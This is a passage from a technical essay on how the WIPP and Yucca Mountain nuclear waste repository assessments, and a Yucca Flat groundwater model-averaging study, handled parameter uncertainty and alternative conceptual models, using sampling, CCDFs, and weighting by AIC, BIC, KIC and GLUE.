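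The analysts varied 57 inputs. They chose each because it had mattered in earlier assessments, because they expected it to matter in this assessment, or because it was of general interest. One input is the permeability of an old borehole after its plugs have decayed, which could be anywhere in a thousandfold range.

The assessment ended up with 57 sampled inputs partly because of its schedule. When the computing had to start, only the 31 inputs to BRAGFLO were ready, so the analysts drew samples for 75 inputs and left 44 unassigned. They set a limit on how many of these each group of investigators could use, and the groups used 26 in total, which brought the number to 57.

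The three Latin hypercube samples, with 100 sets of inputs each, gave 300 CCDFs and used three million futures.

The EPA's requirement on the number of CCDFs is easy to work out if each curve is an independent random draw. One such curve has a 0.99 probability of lying below the 99th percentile, so all n of them lie below it with probability 0.99ⁿ. The rule then requires

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

Helton and colleagues give the minimum number of curves as 298, and the EPA accepted that. The correct minimum is 299, because 298 curves give a probability of 0.94996, just below the required 0.95. The error has no effect because the assessment used 300 curves. Treating the members of a Latin hypercube sample as independent is a rougher approximation, since drawing a value from one interval rules out that interval for the other 99 members.

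The three samples also provide the confidence interval on the mean. For any release size, each sample gives its own estimate of the mean probability of exceeding it: P₁, P₂ and P₃. If P̄ is their average, the standard error is

SE = √[((P₁ − P̄)² + (P₂ − P̄)² + (P₃ − P̄)²) / 6]

and the 95% interval is P̄ ± 4.303 × SE. The multiplier is so large because there are only three estimates. If they were 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 (invented figures), the interval would run from about 0.0085 to 0.0135. The EPA's "95 percent level of statistical confidence" is therefore confidence about sampling error alone.

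### What the assessment found

Helton, Anderson and colleagues report in *Summary Discussion of the 1996 Performance Assessment* that the curves and their 90th percentile fell well below the limit line. The confidence interval on the mean was narrow.

Most of the release was cuttings, the waste that drilling grinds up and carries to the surface. For some sets of inputs, a substantial part was spallings, solid waste that gas pressure forces up the borehole. Reviewers later disputed the spallings model. Brine flowing directly up the borehole added little and often nothing. Groundwater contributed nothing in any of the 300 cases.

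Before deciding whether to certify WIPP, the EPA had Sandia repeat the calculation with some parameter values changed. The EPA concluded that WIPP still met the limits "by a comfortable margin" and certified the site in May 1998. The first waste arrived in March 1999.

The zero for groundwater depends heavily on the model of transport through the Culebra, a water-carrying layer of dolomite above the repository. Helton and colleagues report that, for a few sets of inputs, the release into the Culebra was larger than the releases by all the other routes combined. None of it counted, because in the transport model it never reached the site boundary.

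### One set of models behind every curve

All 300 curves come from the same function f, and all 57 uncertain quantities are inputs to it. Helton and colleagues define the space they sample from as everything that is "possibly the correct vector of parameter values" to use in the WIPP models, so they take the models as given. They also state that the input distributions are conditional on the models selected.

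For the Culebra, for example, the analysts sampled the share of the rock that fractures take up, the spacing between fractures, the porosity of the rock between them, and how strongly americium, plutonium, thorium and uranium stick to that rock. They assumed that contamination moves out of the fractures and into the rock, where some of it sticks. Every sample included both processes, because the lowest porosity in the range is 1% and the range for every sticking coefficient starts above zero.

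A few of the 57 inputs were exceptions. One was a switch between two formulas for how gas and brine flow past each other in a layer of anhydrite, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Another controlled whether microbes break down the waste and produce gas, and Howard and colleagues cite it as a case where the assessment did account for conceptual model uncertainty. Both inputs treat a choice between models as a parameter, which Helton's broad definition of the term allows.

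The microbial switch and the strength of the waste against the drill were the two inputs that contributed most to the uncertainty in the expected total release. The switch's large contribution is a good reason not to assume that the choices the analysts held fixed were minor, though it doesn't prove that they were equally important.

The analysts also fixed the probabilities of the futures, giving the drilling and mining rates single values because the EPA prescribed how to set them. The EPA reasoned that nobody has a reliable method for predicting future societies, and it wanted to limit speculation about them. Helton and colleagues acknowledge that the results are conditional on those values. Since cuttings dominate the releases, doubling the drilling rate would roughly double the average release.

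The drilling rate was not one of the uncertain inputs, which made it simpler to separate chance from lack of knowledge. If it had been, the probabilities of the futures would have differed from one set of inputs to the next, and the analysts could not have treated the distributions of futures and inputs as independent. They relaxed this assumption once, in the repeat calculation for the EPA, by making the chance of hitting pressurised brine an uncertain input.

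### The rival models of 1991 and 1992

Earlier assessments of WIPP had compared different models of the site. Helton (1995), in *Effect of Alternative Conceptual Models in a Preliminary Performance Assessment*, examined alternatives for the 1991 assessment. In the preferred model, corrosion and microbes produced gas in the repository, and the Culebra was "dual-porosity", meaning that both the fractures and the rock between them affected transport.

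Sandia National Laboratories' *Preliminary Performance Assessment for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, December 1992* (1992) compared three models of transport in the Culebra. In the first, contamination moves from the fractures into the rock and sticks to it. In the second, it moves into the rock but doesn't stick. In the third, it stays in the fractures. This is much like the disagreement over pores and cracks at Yucca Mountain.

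The analysts also used two ways of estimating how often people would drill. One drew on the judgement of an expert panel. The other, which they had used in 1991, took the highest rate indicated in the EPA's guidance and made releases more likely. For boreholes drilled 1,000 years after closure, the results were:

| Transport in the Culebra | Drilling estimate | How far the mean CCDF lay below the EPA limits |
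|---|---|---|
| Fractures and rock, with sticking | Expert panel | More than a factor of 10 |
| Fractures and rock, no sticking | Higher rate | About a factor of 10 |
| Fractures only | Higher rate | Less than a factor of 10 |

Sandia National Laboratories considered the first combination the most realistic. The second and third differ only in the transport model, so removing movement into the rock reduced a tenfold margin but did not eliminate it. The first and second differ in both the sticking and the drilling rate, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to either one alone. The higher drilling rate significantly increased the probability of releases under every transport model.

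All three mean curves met the limits, which is some evidence that a fracture-only Culebra would not have changed the EPA's decision in 1998. The evidence isn't strong, because Sandia described the 1992 models and data as incomplete and the results as unsuitable for a final comparison with the rules. The 1996 assessment also used different drilling rates and a different method of sampling futures. Someone would have to run the fracture-only model with the 1996 inputs to know how it would have affected the 300 curves.

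### Why the comparison disappeared

The published accounts don't give a single reason for dropping the rival models of the Culebra, but the purpose of the work had changed. The 1992 assessment was meant to guide research, and comparing models was a way to find out which experiments were worth doing, whereas the 1996 assessment had to support a legal decision. Reviewing ten years' work on WIPP, Helton and colleagues list the examination of alternative models among the benefits of repeating an assessment. They thought the final assessment should use a well-tested system "that will produce no surprises".

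The rules gave the department little reason to keep the comparison. Howard and colleagues find extensive references to parameter uncertainty in 40 CFR 194, but no specific reference to conceptual model uncertainty in either 40 CFR 194 or 40 CFR 191. The EPA left the models largely to peer review. The EPA's main test also applies to the mean of a single population of CCDFs. With three models of the Culebra, the department would have had to either assign each a probability or apply the test three times, and section 194.34 has no instructions for either.

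The department considered alternative models before the final run, and Howard and colleagues describe how it chose among them. It used a simpler model where a more complex one would not affect the results, and an established model where the alternatives made no difference. Elsewhere it could choose the more conservative model, meaning the one more likely to overstate the release, or the one that covered a wider range of uncertainties. During its review, the EPA received a table listing the alternatives and how the assessment had dealt with each.

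It is reasonable to drop an alternative model if someone has checked that it doesn't change the final result. But a model that has no effect under one set of inputs may have a large effect under another.

Choosing a conservative model is hard because an assumption can be pessimistic for one kind of release and optimistic for another. Helton and colleagues give the example of a highly permeable borehole, which is a pessimistic assumption for contamination reaching the Culebra, because brine flows up more easily, but an optimistic one for spallings and direct brine releases. They argue that analysts should avoid conservative assumptions altogether and aim for results that are neither deliberately pessimistic nor deliberately optimistic. A model that the department chose for its pessimism doesn't fit that aim, and the 300 curves don't show how pessimistic it was.

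### Changing the models at recertification

The Department of Energy can revise its models at recertification. The first recertification was due by March 2004, five years after the first waste arrived, and Helton and colleagues expected better models of spallings and direct brine releases by then.

In preparation, the department changed three of its conceptual models, including how they represent flow in the Salado, the salt formation that holds the repository. The rules require peer review of such models. *Salado Flow Conceptual Models* (Caporuscio, Gibbons and Oswald, 2003) reports that the review panel found the changes generally sound. The panel also examined gas pressures and brine levels from selected cases and judged the new results acceptably close to those of 1996. *Impact of Proposed Disturbed Rock Zone Conceptual Model Modifications* describes a separate proposal to update two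 conceptual models with new site data. One represents the zone of cracked salt around the excavations, which is an important part of the flow calculation.

In the 2003 review, the panel compared the old models with the new ones to decide whether the replacement was acceptable. In 1992, Sandia had compared competing models of the Culebra, any of which might be right, and had reported a separate mean curve for each combination it tested.

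## How the Yucca Mountain assessments handled alternative conceptual models

The EPA's rules for WIPP required the Department of Energy (DOE) to describe the plausible alternative conceptual models it had seriously considered but not used, and to explain why it had rejected them. The NRC's rules for Yucca Mountain go further by requiring DOE to consider alternative conceptual models that are "consistent with available data and current scientific understanding" and to evaluate how they affect the repository's performance (10 CFR 63.114, paragraph (c) in 2002 and now paragraph (a)(3)). A separate paragraph covers uncertainty in parameter values, so sampling the inputs to a single model would not satisfy the rule.

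The rule doesn't specify how many alternative models to consider, how to combine their results, or whether the site passes if one model meets the dose limit and another exceeds it. DOE and its contractors had to decide these things themselves, and their approach changed between the first assessment in 1991 and the licence application in 2008.

### The expected dose

The EPA's original standard covered only the first 10,000 years. A court rejected it because the EPA had not followed the National Academy of Sciences, which wanted the standard to cover the whole period of geologic stability. The EPA and the NRC then proposed a second limit, for the period after 10,000 years, of 350 millirem a year, applied to the median of the calculated doses. The final rule cut this limit to 100 millirem and applied it to the mean. Helton, Hansen and Sallaberry (2011), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis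 in performance assessment*, report that the analysts expected the change and designed the 2008 assessment to calculate both the median and the mean.

The switch from the median to the mean greatly changes how much an alternative model can affect the result. In the earlier two-model example, where model B has a weight of 0.1, the mean dose is 1.9 and the median is about 1.04. If model B predicted 1,000, the mean would rise to about 101, while the median would stay at 1.04. Under the proposed rule, which used the median, a model that the analysts thought improbable could therefore have predicted an arbitrarily high dose without affecting the result.

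The "dose" in the standard is an average over possible futures. With a standing for one future and e for one set of uncertain inputs, the expected dose at time t is

D(t | e) = ∫ D(t | a, e) p(a | e) da

which averages over the aleatory uncertainty. The analysts repeat this for 300 sets of inputs, which gives 300 curves, and average those as well:

mean dose at time t ≈ [D(t | e₁) + D(t | e₂) + … + D(t | e₃₀₀)] / 300

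Suppose that molten rock enters the repository with a probability of one in 100 million per year, and that from then on a person nearby would receive 1,000 millirem a year (an invented figure). By year 10,000 there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that this has happened, so it adds 0.1 millirem to the expected dose for that year. In almost all possible futures the person receives nothing from it, and in a very few they receive 1,000 millirem. WIPP's CCDFs would show that difference, but an expected dose curve shows only the average.

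The Yucca Mountain analysts treated the rate of such events as uncertain and sampled it over a range from zero to 7.76 × 10⁻⁷ per year, whereas the WIPP analysts avoided sampling the drilling rate. At the highest sampled event rate, the same event would add about 7.7 millirem to the expected dose at year 10,000. The spread of the 300 curves therefore reflects uncertainty about both the likelihood of the events and their effects.

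To do the averaging, the analysts split the problem into seven cases. DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report in the licence application, lists them as igneous intrusion, volcanic eruption, seismic ground motion, fault movement, early failure of waste packages from manufacturing or handling defects, early failure of the titanium drip shields above the packages, and a "nominal" case in which none of these happens. For ground motion in the first 10,000 years, the analysts calculated doses for 30 combinations of six earthquake dates and five amounts of damage, then integrated over them. For the million-year calculation, they switched to random sampling because corrosion weakens the packages, which changes how much damage each earthquake does.

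The total is the sum of the cases, which assumes that two kinds of event together do no more harm than the two separately. All 300 curves share this modelling choice, and DOE estimated how much it distorts the total.

### From two flow models to three flow fields

The first TSPA, in 1991, calculated releases under two rival models of how water flows through the mountain. In the composite-porosity model, water in the pores and water in the cracks stay in balance, so the cracks carry much water only where the rock is nearly saturated. In the "weeps" model, water runs down the cracks and doesn't interact with the rock beside them. This choice is close to the one between pores and cracks in the example from the first section.

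Ten years later, when the project was preparing to recommend the site, its treatment of alternative conceptual models had become inconsistent. In September 2000 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, a federal body that oversees the programme, wrote to DOE that projections of the repository's performance would be incomplete without a meaningful quantification of uncertainty. The project then had nine specialists review all the documents supporting the assessment, most of whom had not worked on them. In *Evaluation of Uncertainty Treatment in the Technical Documents Supporting TSPA-SR*, Rogers, Greenberg and colleagues (2001) describe conceptual model uncertainty as one of the most difficult issues the project faced. They found that analysts rarely put alternative conceptual models directly into a probabilistic calculation.

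The earthquake hazard study was one of the exceptions. Its analysts developed several models of the region's tectonics and used all of them to calculate the hazard. The treatment of stress corrosion cracking, in which metal under tension cracks in a corrosive environment, was more typical. The waste package analysts developed two models of it and passed only the more pessimistic one on to the TSPA. Rogers and colleagues call this a good example of developing alternatives, but they also found that the TSPA documents sometimes left out the fact that analysts had made such a choice. Readers then couldn't tell that the final result contained a deliberately pessimistic component, or how much difference it made.

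The reviewers found that three calibrated sets of flow fields contained all the uncertainty about water flow above the water table, and that someone reviewing the TSPA would have great difficulty working this out. The project's view of flow through the mountain had changed since 1991 as field evidence came in, so there may have been good reasons to stop running the original two models. But the reviewers found that most areas lacked a clear description of the conceptual model, its basis and its uncertainties, which an outsider would need to judge those reasons.

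Although this review was deliberately critical, the team thought that all the uncertainties the project had identified reached the TSPA in some form. It mostly complained that the process for incorporating them was inconsistent and hard to follow.

The NRC had similar concerns. DOE agreed with the NRC to document a method for handling alternative models, which was required not to lead to an underestimate of risk. DOE set out the method in the April 2002 manual, the source of the definitions used in earlier sections.

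### The 2002 procedure

Rechard and colleagues divide the work between two main roles. The subject matter expert is generally the principal investigator who knows the existing model of a process best. The abstraction team lead handles alternative models for the whole project, so that people working on groundwater get the same guidance as people working on corrosion.

An alternative has to pass three tests:

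- It differs significantly from the existing model.
- It is consistent with the available data and current scientific understanding.
- It is reasonable, which means that it has some precedent, such as use by other analysts, and a plausible physical basis.

The last test comes from NRC guidance on changes to nuclear power plants, which adds that the search for alternatives need not be exhaustive.

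The team lead first gives the expert a list of the inputs and model components that mattered most in earlier assessments. The expert checks the alternatives the project has already considered against current data, then uses the list to decide where new alternatives would be most useful. The project would develop alternatives only in areas with sensitive or key parameters, those whose values noticeably affected earlier results. Finally, the expert judges whether any candidate passes the three tests. If only one model fits all the information, the expert may treat the uncertainty about alternatives as insignificant, as long as the assessment includes the important parameter uncertainty in that model.

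If an alternative passes, the expert and a modeller turn it into equations and check it against data or by some other suitable method. They don't check it against the existing model, because the two are meant to differ. They then compare the two models' results for their part of the repository. If the results are similar, the model uncertainty is insignificant and the work can stop. Otherwise, the expert sends the alternative to the team lead, with weights for how much confidence each model deserves.

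The team lead decides whether the choice affects the TSPA. If it doesn't, the team lead picks one model to carry forward and records why. If the effect looks important enough to quantify, there are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | When it applies | What the analysts do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled choice | Scientists would generally accept either model | Add an input that selects between the models, with the expert's weights as probabilities |
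| Separate runs | The alternative is controversial, or its effect on the whole system is significant | Run the full TSPA once for each model and report each result |
| Conservative choice | The team lead prefers it to separate runs | Use only the most conservative alternative along with the existing model, and show that it really is conservative in the full TSPA |

Sampling the choice of model corresponds to Helton's label for alternative models, and the procedure requires analysts who do this to check for risk dilution. Sandia instead ran the alternatives separately for the Culebra in 1992. It makes sense to run controversial models separately, because people who disagree about a model will also disagree about its weight, and a reader who rejects the weights can still use the separate results. But the NRC's limit applies to a single mean, and the procedure has no rule for when one run passes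 and another fails.

The EPA had warned, in a passage that Rechard and colleagues quote, that a bounding analysis may not bound anything if the analysts don't fully understand the uncertainties. The procedure therefore calls for proof that a model chosen as conservative is conservative in the full system. The most direct proof is to run the competing models through the TSPA and compare the doses, but analysts who had done that could already report each model's results separately.

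As written, these requirements were a big improvement. The expert had to list the alternatives considered, record each decision and its basis, and justify any finding that only one model was acceptable. An appendix to the TSPA would list every alternative in use. The project also had to describe the conditions its models left out and how the omissions might affect the results. An outsider with these documents could dispute a particular decision, which had been difficult with the site recommendation.

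### Alternatives the procedure could miss

The rule about sensitive parameters can save the effort of developing rival models of things that don't matter, but analysts measure sensitivity with the existing model. If that model predicts no release by some route whatever its inputs are, all the inputs for that route will look unimportant, and the project will have no reason to develop an alternative model in which the route matters.

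The Culebra at WIPP shows how this can happen. Groundwater added nothing to the release in any of the 300 cases from 1996, so no input to the Culebra transport model could have affected the total, and an analyst following the 2002 procedure would have left the Culebra off the list. But that result depended on the transport model, and Sandia's 1992 comparison had already shown that a different model of the Culebra could bring releases closer to the EPA's limits.

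The procedure partly protects against this. The expert's review covered all older alternatives, whether or not their inputs were sensitive, and the expert also had to reconsider features and processes that earlier screening had excluded if they related to key parameters. That might bring back an old alternative, but it would be less likely to produce a new one in an area that everyone considered unimportant.

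Another concern is that the expert who decides whether only one model fits is generally the investigator most familiar with the existing model, and has often spent years developing it. The written justification and the team lead's involvement are checks on the expert's judgement, but the team lead covers every subject and will usually know less than the expert about any one of them. An expert who disagreed with the team lead could appeal to the project's manager. Rechard and colleagues describe no similar route for an outside scientist who thought the expert had dismissed an alternative too quickly.

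The procedure also leaves out any model that nobody has thought of. If the data rule out every known alternative, it's fair to give those alternatives no weight, but the procedure then treats the remaining uncertainty as parameter uncertainty.

The test of reasonableness can also work against new hypotheses, since they may have no precedent. The NRC's guidance is clearly meant to prevent opponents from demanding endless far-fetched calculations. Precedent is probably a decent guide to what is plausible for a reactor with decades of operating experience, but it is a weaker guide for a repository that has to work for a million years.

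Rechard and colleagues also list reasons why the project had left out alternative models. Sometimes the chosen model was more realistic or observations contradicted the alternative, which are both good reasons. In other cases there weren't enough data to develop and validate the alternative. That reason is hard to reconcile with the standard of "reasonable expectation", under which DOE could not exclude an alternative merely because it was difficult to quantify precisely. A shortage of data is usually why there are several plausible models.

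### Too many combinations

The project set these limits because it wanted to concentrate on what affected the dose and didn't plan to redo all the work from the site recommendation. Rechard and colleagues also point to the "potentially onerous" number of combinations. If ten parts of the repository each have two models, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the TSPA. With 300 sets of inputs for each version, the analysts would have to do 307,200 runs.

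This is a strong argument against running every version separately, but a weaker one against sampling. The ten inputs that select between models can go into the same Latin hypercube sample as the other inputs. If the two models in each pair have equal weights, a sample of 300 contains 150 runs of each, and each combination of models from any two pairs appears in about 75 runs. Most of the 1,024 versions would never be run, just as most combinations of ordinary input values never are, but the sample would still show which model choices mattered most and whether any two interacted strongly.

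Sampling can't reduce the work of building the models. Each alternative needs equations, a computer program, checks against data and links to the other components. Analysts must also assign weights to the alternatives, and each set of weights could be disputed. The project's decision to build only a few alternatives is therefore understandable, even if the number of combinations wasn't the best reason for it.

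### The 2008 assessment

The assessment in the 2008 licence application had 392 epistemic inputs, compared with 57 in the WIPP assessment, and used a Latin hypercube sample of 300. DOE repeated the calculation with three separate samples, and for the nominal case also compared samples of 300 and 1,000. As at WIPP, these comparisons test only whether the sample is large enough.

The calculated mean annual dose was far below the limits. It peaked at about 0.24 millirem in the first 10,000 years, when the limit was 15 millirem, and at about 2 millirem in the rest of the million years, when the limit was 100. Most of the dose resulted from earthquakes and igneous intrusion. Helton and colleagues report no dose for the first 20,000 years in the nominal case.

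A margin this large offers some protection against a wrong model. Suppose the analysts had missed an alternative for the later period that deserved a weight of 0.1. That alternative would have to predict a dose of about 980 millirem, nearly 500 times the calculated peak, to push the mean above 100 millirem. Rival models of a single component might not often differ that much in their effect on the final dose. However, the margin was itself calculated from the chosen models, and an error that affected several barriers at once could reduce it by more than a comparison of one component would suggest.

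The analysts measured how strongly each input correlated with the results to see which ones mattered. In the nominal case, the dose depended mainly on how the corrosion rate of the waste packages' nickel alloy changes with temperature and on the strength of the metal in their outer lids. Stronger lid metal led to more cracked welds.

Helton and colleagues also tracked neptunium, a long-lived radioactive element, in a scenario where an igneous event damages every waste package ten years after the repository closes. Uncertainty about the rock above the water table had little effect on how much neptunium passed through it. Over 10,000 years, about half of the neptunium that entered this rock came out at the bottom, and most of the rest diffused from the cracks into the surrounding rock.

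This result means that, for neptunium in this case, the old dispute about cracks matters by at most a factor of about two over 10,000 years. If the neptunium had stayed in the cracks, as in the weeps model, at most all of it would have come out, which is about twice as much. The factor could be much larger for an element that the rock holds back more strongly. Below the water table, the rock could delay neptunium by well over 20,000 years, so alternative models of that zone could have changed the answer more.

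### Which alternatives reached the 300 curves

DOE says that the results account for uncertainties in data, parameters and models. It had a way to sample a choice between models. It used one sampled input to choose among four maps of how much water soaks into the mountain, at the 10th, 30th, 50th and 90th percentiles. It used another to choose low, mean or high thermal conductivity for the rock, and a third to choose a low, medium or high distribution of corrosion rates.

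But these are different settings of the same kind of model. Helton and colleagues describe 28 of the 392 inputs, chosen because they stood out in the sensitivity analyses, and present none of them as a choice between conceptual models. The other 364 may include some such choices, but if so, they didn't have enough influence to make the list. For flow and transport above the water table, the assessment used a single approach, in which water moves through the cracks and the pores as two connected systems. That approach includes both of the 1991 ideas in a sense, but it fixes how the two systems exchange water and dissolved material.

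For earthquakes, a panel of experts had produced a family of hazard curves that reflected their different views of the region's geology. This was the exception that the 2001 reviewers had praised. The TSPA used only the mean of those curves. DOE calls this conservative compared with using the median, because the mean usually lies above the 80th percentile of the family. For rare events, using the mean hazard gives roughly the right mean dose, which is what the regulation asks for. But it also removes the experts' disagreement from the spread of the 300 dose curves. That spread therefore omits uncertainty from one of the few places where the project had carefully represented rival models.

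Elsewhere DOE relied on pessimistic assumptions. The model assumed that if molten rock reached any tunnel, it would destroy every waste package and drip shield in the repository. It also assumed that if a drip shield failed early, the package beneath it would corrode over its whole surface as soon as water dripped on it. The application includes a separate "performance margin analysis" that estimates the combined effect of the most important of these assumptions on the dose. This answers part of the 2001 criticism, because it lets a reader see how pessimistic the main result is.

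DOE also compared its results with a simplified version of the TSPA and with a separate assessment by the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds. An independent assessment is better suited than the 2002 procedure to catching hypotheses that a project's own staff no longer question. The dose comparison with the institute's assessment covered only the nominal case and early package failures, so it left out earthquakes and igneous intrusion, which caused most of the dose.

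### The NRC staff's finding

In October 2014 the NRC staff published the volume of its safety evaluation that covers the period after the repository closes. The staff reviewed the uncertainty in each model in the assessment and found that the application met the NRC's requirements, including the one in 10 CFR 63.114 to consider alternative conceptual models.

The finding deserves weight because the staff had its own specialists and had questioned DOE about these models for years, but its scope is limited. Under the staff's review plan, which DOE quotes, conservative models can substitute for more data, and reviewers are to consider whether the approach would overestimate the dose rather than underestimate it. A set of pessimistic models can pass that test even if no one knows how much the plausible models differ. The staff could therefore accept the treatment of alternatives as adequate for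 a decision about the dose limit without finding that the 300 curves showed the full uncertainty.

Nobody has tested the finding at a hearing. A licensing board suspended the proceedings in 2011, before it heard the State of Nevada's objections to the assessment.

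## Calculations that change the conceptual model and hold the data fixed

The NRC staff could accept DOE's pessimistic models without knowing how far the plausible ones disagreed. Giving several models the same data and comparing their results shows this directly. The idea was still new in 1990, when Gallegos wrote in *Preliminary assessment of the impact of conceptual model uncertainty on site performance* that most of the effort had gone into uncertainty about data and parameters. Nobody then had a systematic way to deal with uncertainty about the conceptual model.

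### Six models of the same tuff

Two years later Gallegos, the Sandia analyst who worked with Brown on the rule for approving a site, published such a comparison in *An investigation of the impact of conceptual model uncertainty*. It used six one-dimensional models of a hypothetical repository in unsaturated, fractured tuff, the kind of volcanic rock found at Yucca Mountain. The six differed only in their basic assumptions and used the same mathematical and numerical models, data, and input ranges. The calculation left out future events such as drilling.

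Each model produced a CCDF of the total release to the water table. Since nearly everything else was the same, Gallegos could attribute the differences between the curves mainly to the assumptions, and concluded that the assumptions can have a "significant impact" on how well the site appears to perform. The release to the water table is only an intermediate result, so a large change in it may not mean a large change in the dose to a person kilometres away.

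Keeping the input ranges fixed isolates the effect of the assumptions, but in practice an analyst who switched from flow through pores to flow through cracks would also re-estimate the inputs from the site's measurements. That could bring the two models' predictions closer together or push them further apart. Holding only the measurements fixed and estimating the best inputs separately for each model gives a fairer comparison of models that analysts might use.

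### Twenty-five models of Yucca Flat

Ye, Pohlmann and colleagues made this second sort of comparison in *A Model-Averaging Method for Assessing Groundwater Conceptual Model Uncertainty* (2010). They studied Yucca Flat, which is part of the Nevada Test Site, not the proposed repository. Between 1962 and 1966, the United States conducted three underground nuclear tests in a body of granite just north of the flat. DOE wanted to estimate how much radioactivity groundwater might carry out of the granite, which depends on where the water flows.

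Two parts of the problem were especially uncertain. One was recharge, the water that soaks down from the surface and reaches the groundwater. Ye and colleagues had five estimates of it:

- a rule of thumb that relates recharge to rainfall at each elevation, which gave the most water
- a simulation of water soaking into the ground that includes runoff from one area onto another
- the same simulation without runoff, which gave the least water
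- a calculation from the amount of chloride in rain and groundwater, with no recharge where loose sediment covers the rock
- the same chloride calculation, with no recharge below 1,237 metres either

The other was the geology, which had five interpretations. One came from the US Geological Survey, and another, called the base interpretation, came from a more detailed local study. The remaining three modified the base interpretation. One rearranged the rock layers around a thrust fault, one added a barrier to flow on the east side of the granite, and one did both. Combining the five geologies with the five recharge estimates gave 25 models.

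Each model ran inside an existing computer model of the whole Death Valley region, which other analysts had fitted to 4,963 measurements. Only 59 of the measurements came from northern Yucca Flat. Of those 59, 50 were of hydraulic head (roughly the level that water reaches in a well) and nine were of changes in head. Ye and colleagues calibrated all 25 models by adjusting the uncertain inputs until the simulated values matched the measured ones as closely as possible. They then used the 59 local measurements to judge the models.

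### Turning fit into weights

Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each model. That is hard to calculate for a groundwater model with many uncertain inputs, so analysts usually approximate it from how well the calibrated model fits the data. For each measurement, they take the difference between the measured and simulated values, adjust it for the precision of the measurement, and square it. The sum of these squares, S, is smaller when the fit is better.

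S alone would favour complicated models, because a model with more adjustable inputs can bend closer to the data. Information criteria correct for this by adding a penalty. With N measurements and k adjustable inputs, two of the common ones are

AIC = N ln(S/N) + 2k

BIC = N ln(S/N) + k ln N

and a lower score is better. AICc is a version of AIC with a larger penalty for small data sets. KIC also takes into account how tightly the data pin down the inputs. It favours a model that fits well over a wide range of input values over one that fits only at a precise setting. The weight of model k is then

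new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−score / 2)

The two best models under AIC and BIC both use the thrust-fault geology. One takes its recharge from the simulation with runoff and the other from the stricter chloride calculation. The runoff model fits slightly better, which improves its score by about 3.4, but it has two more adjustable inputs. The penalty for those inputs is 4.0 under AIC and 8.2 under BIC (because ln 59 is about 4.1), so the runoff model scores worse overall by 0.6 under AIC and by 4.8 under BIC. If the two models start with equal weights, the runoff model ends up with 42% of their combined weight under AIC and 8% under BIC.

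| Criterion | Thrust geology, runoff simulation | Thrust geology, stricter chloride calculation | Base geology, simulation without runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 42% | 58% | 0 |
| AICc | 24% | 76% | 0 |
| BIC | 8% | 92% | 0 |
| KIC | 66% | 0.2% | 34% |

Every criterion gave practically all the weight to two of the 25 models. Three criteria gave it to the same two models but split it differently between them, and KIC gave it to a different pair.

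The choice between AIC and BIC changes the between-model variance, which for two models is the product of their weights times the squared difference of their means. For the two thrust-geology models, the product of the weights is 0.24 under AIC and 0.08 under BIC. An analyst using AIC would therefore report about three times as much between-model variance as one using BIC, from the same two models and the same 59 measurements.

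### Why the criteria are so severe

A model can have almost no weight without fitting the data badly. The thrust geology with the less strict chloride calculation had the same number of adjustable inputs as the model with the highest AIC weight, and its S was about 32% larger. Its AIC weight was 0.02%, roughly one three-thousandth of that model's.

The algebra shows why. Apart from the penalty, exp(−score/2) is proportional to

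S^(−N/2)

and with 59 measurements the exponent is −29.5. A modest difference in S, raised to nearly the thirtieth power, becomes enormous. The formula treats the 59 errors as separate pieces of evidence. If the same flaw in a model throws off several neighbouring wells at once, they amount to fewer than 59, and the exponent should be smaller.

Ye and colleagues had calibrated the models against data from the whole region but scored them on the local data only, and they also didn't know whether the theory behind the criteria still held in that case. They objected to the outcome too, because the 25 models predicted significantly different flows out of the area, and the models the criteria selected predicted more flow than the average of all 25. Using only two models might bias the answer and make it look too certain.

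They turned to a method called generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation, or GLUE. The form they used gives each model a weight proportional to its old weight times

S^(−E)

where E is a number the analyst chooses. If E is zero, the fit has no effect. If E is very large, the best model takes everything. Apart from the penalties, then, the information criteria and this version of GLUE are the same formula with different exponents. With E at 1, a model whose S is 32% larger gets about three-quarters of the winner's weight, compared with one three-thousandth under AIC.

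The GLUE weights ranged from 1% to 14%, and the top five models together had slightly less than half the total. That keeps all 25 models in the calculation, but the method doesn't penalise complexity, and the data don't determine E. It is also somewhat circular to reject the criteria partly because they left so little model uncertainty, when the study's purpose was to include it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their choice doesn't make GLUE theoretically better, and that a proper comparison would need cross-validation, which means fitting the models to some of the data and testing them on the rest.

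### How much of the variance came from the models

For each model, Ye and colleagues drew random values of hydraulic conductivity (how easily water passes through the rock) and calculated the mean and spread of the predicted heads and flows. They then combined the models using the GLUE weights. Between-model variance dominated the total variance in both size and spatial pattern. Throughout the area, the combined uncertainty was larger than that of either individual model they compared it with.

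The geology mattered more than the recharge. Moving the layers around the thrust fault changed the flow at every depth in the model, whereas the recharge method affected only the top layers.

This is good evidence that a single-model assessment of Yucca Flat would have badly understated the uncertainty. The exact split between within-model and between-model variance is less certain, and the weights are only one reason. The within-model variance covers uncertainty in the conductivity alone, and the analysts kept the inputs they did not recalibrate at their regional-model values. Varying more inputs would have raised the within-model variance. In the other direction, the analysts acknowledge other kinds of model uncertainty in the region that the 25 models leave out.

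### The experts' favourite was not the best fit

The old weights in this study came from two panels of experts, one for recharge and one for geology. The geology panel gave the most weight to the base interpretation. It considered the thrust-fault alternative less plausible than the barrier alternative because of evidence from drill holes and geophysical surveys. After calibration, the thrust-fault geology fitted best. The recharge panel's second choice, the rule of thumb based on elevation, did poorly in the calibration.

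The experts may still be right, because the panels considered evidence that the 59 head measurements don't contain, and a geological model can fit the heads well for the wrong reasons. Bayes' rule is supposed to combine both kinds of evidence, but the two methods combine them in very different proportions. The experts' favourite combination, the base geology with the runoff simulation, started with a weight of 8.4%, about twice the average. Under GLUE, using the experts' weights instead of equal ones raised its final weight from 6% to 13%.

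Under AIC, the experts' opinion would have made no practical difference. The model they favoured scored 29 points worse than the best-scoring model, so they would have had to think it more than two million times as probable for the two to end up with equal weight. No panel holds so strong an opinion about the geological layers under a desert. Eliciting weights is therefore mostly wasted effort if the analyst then uses AIC on a data set like this one.

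### Adding uncertainty about the future

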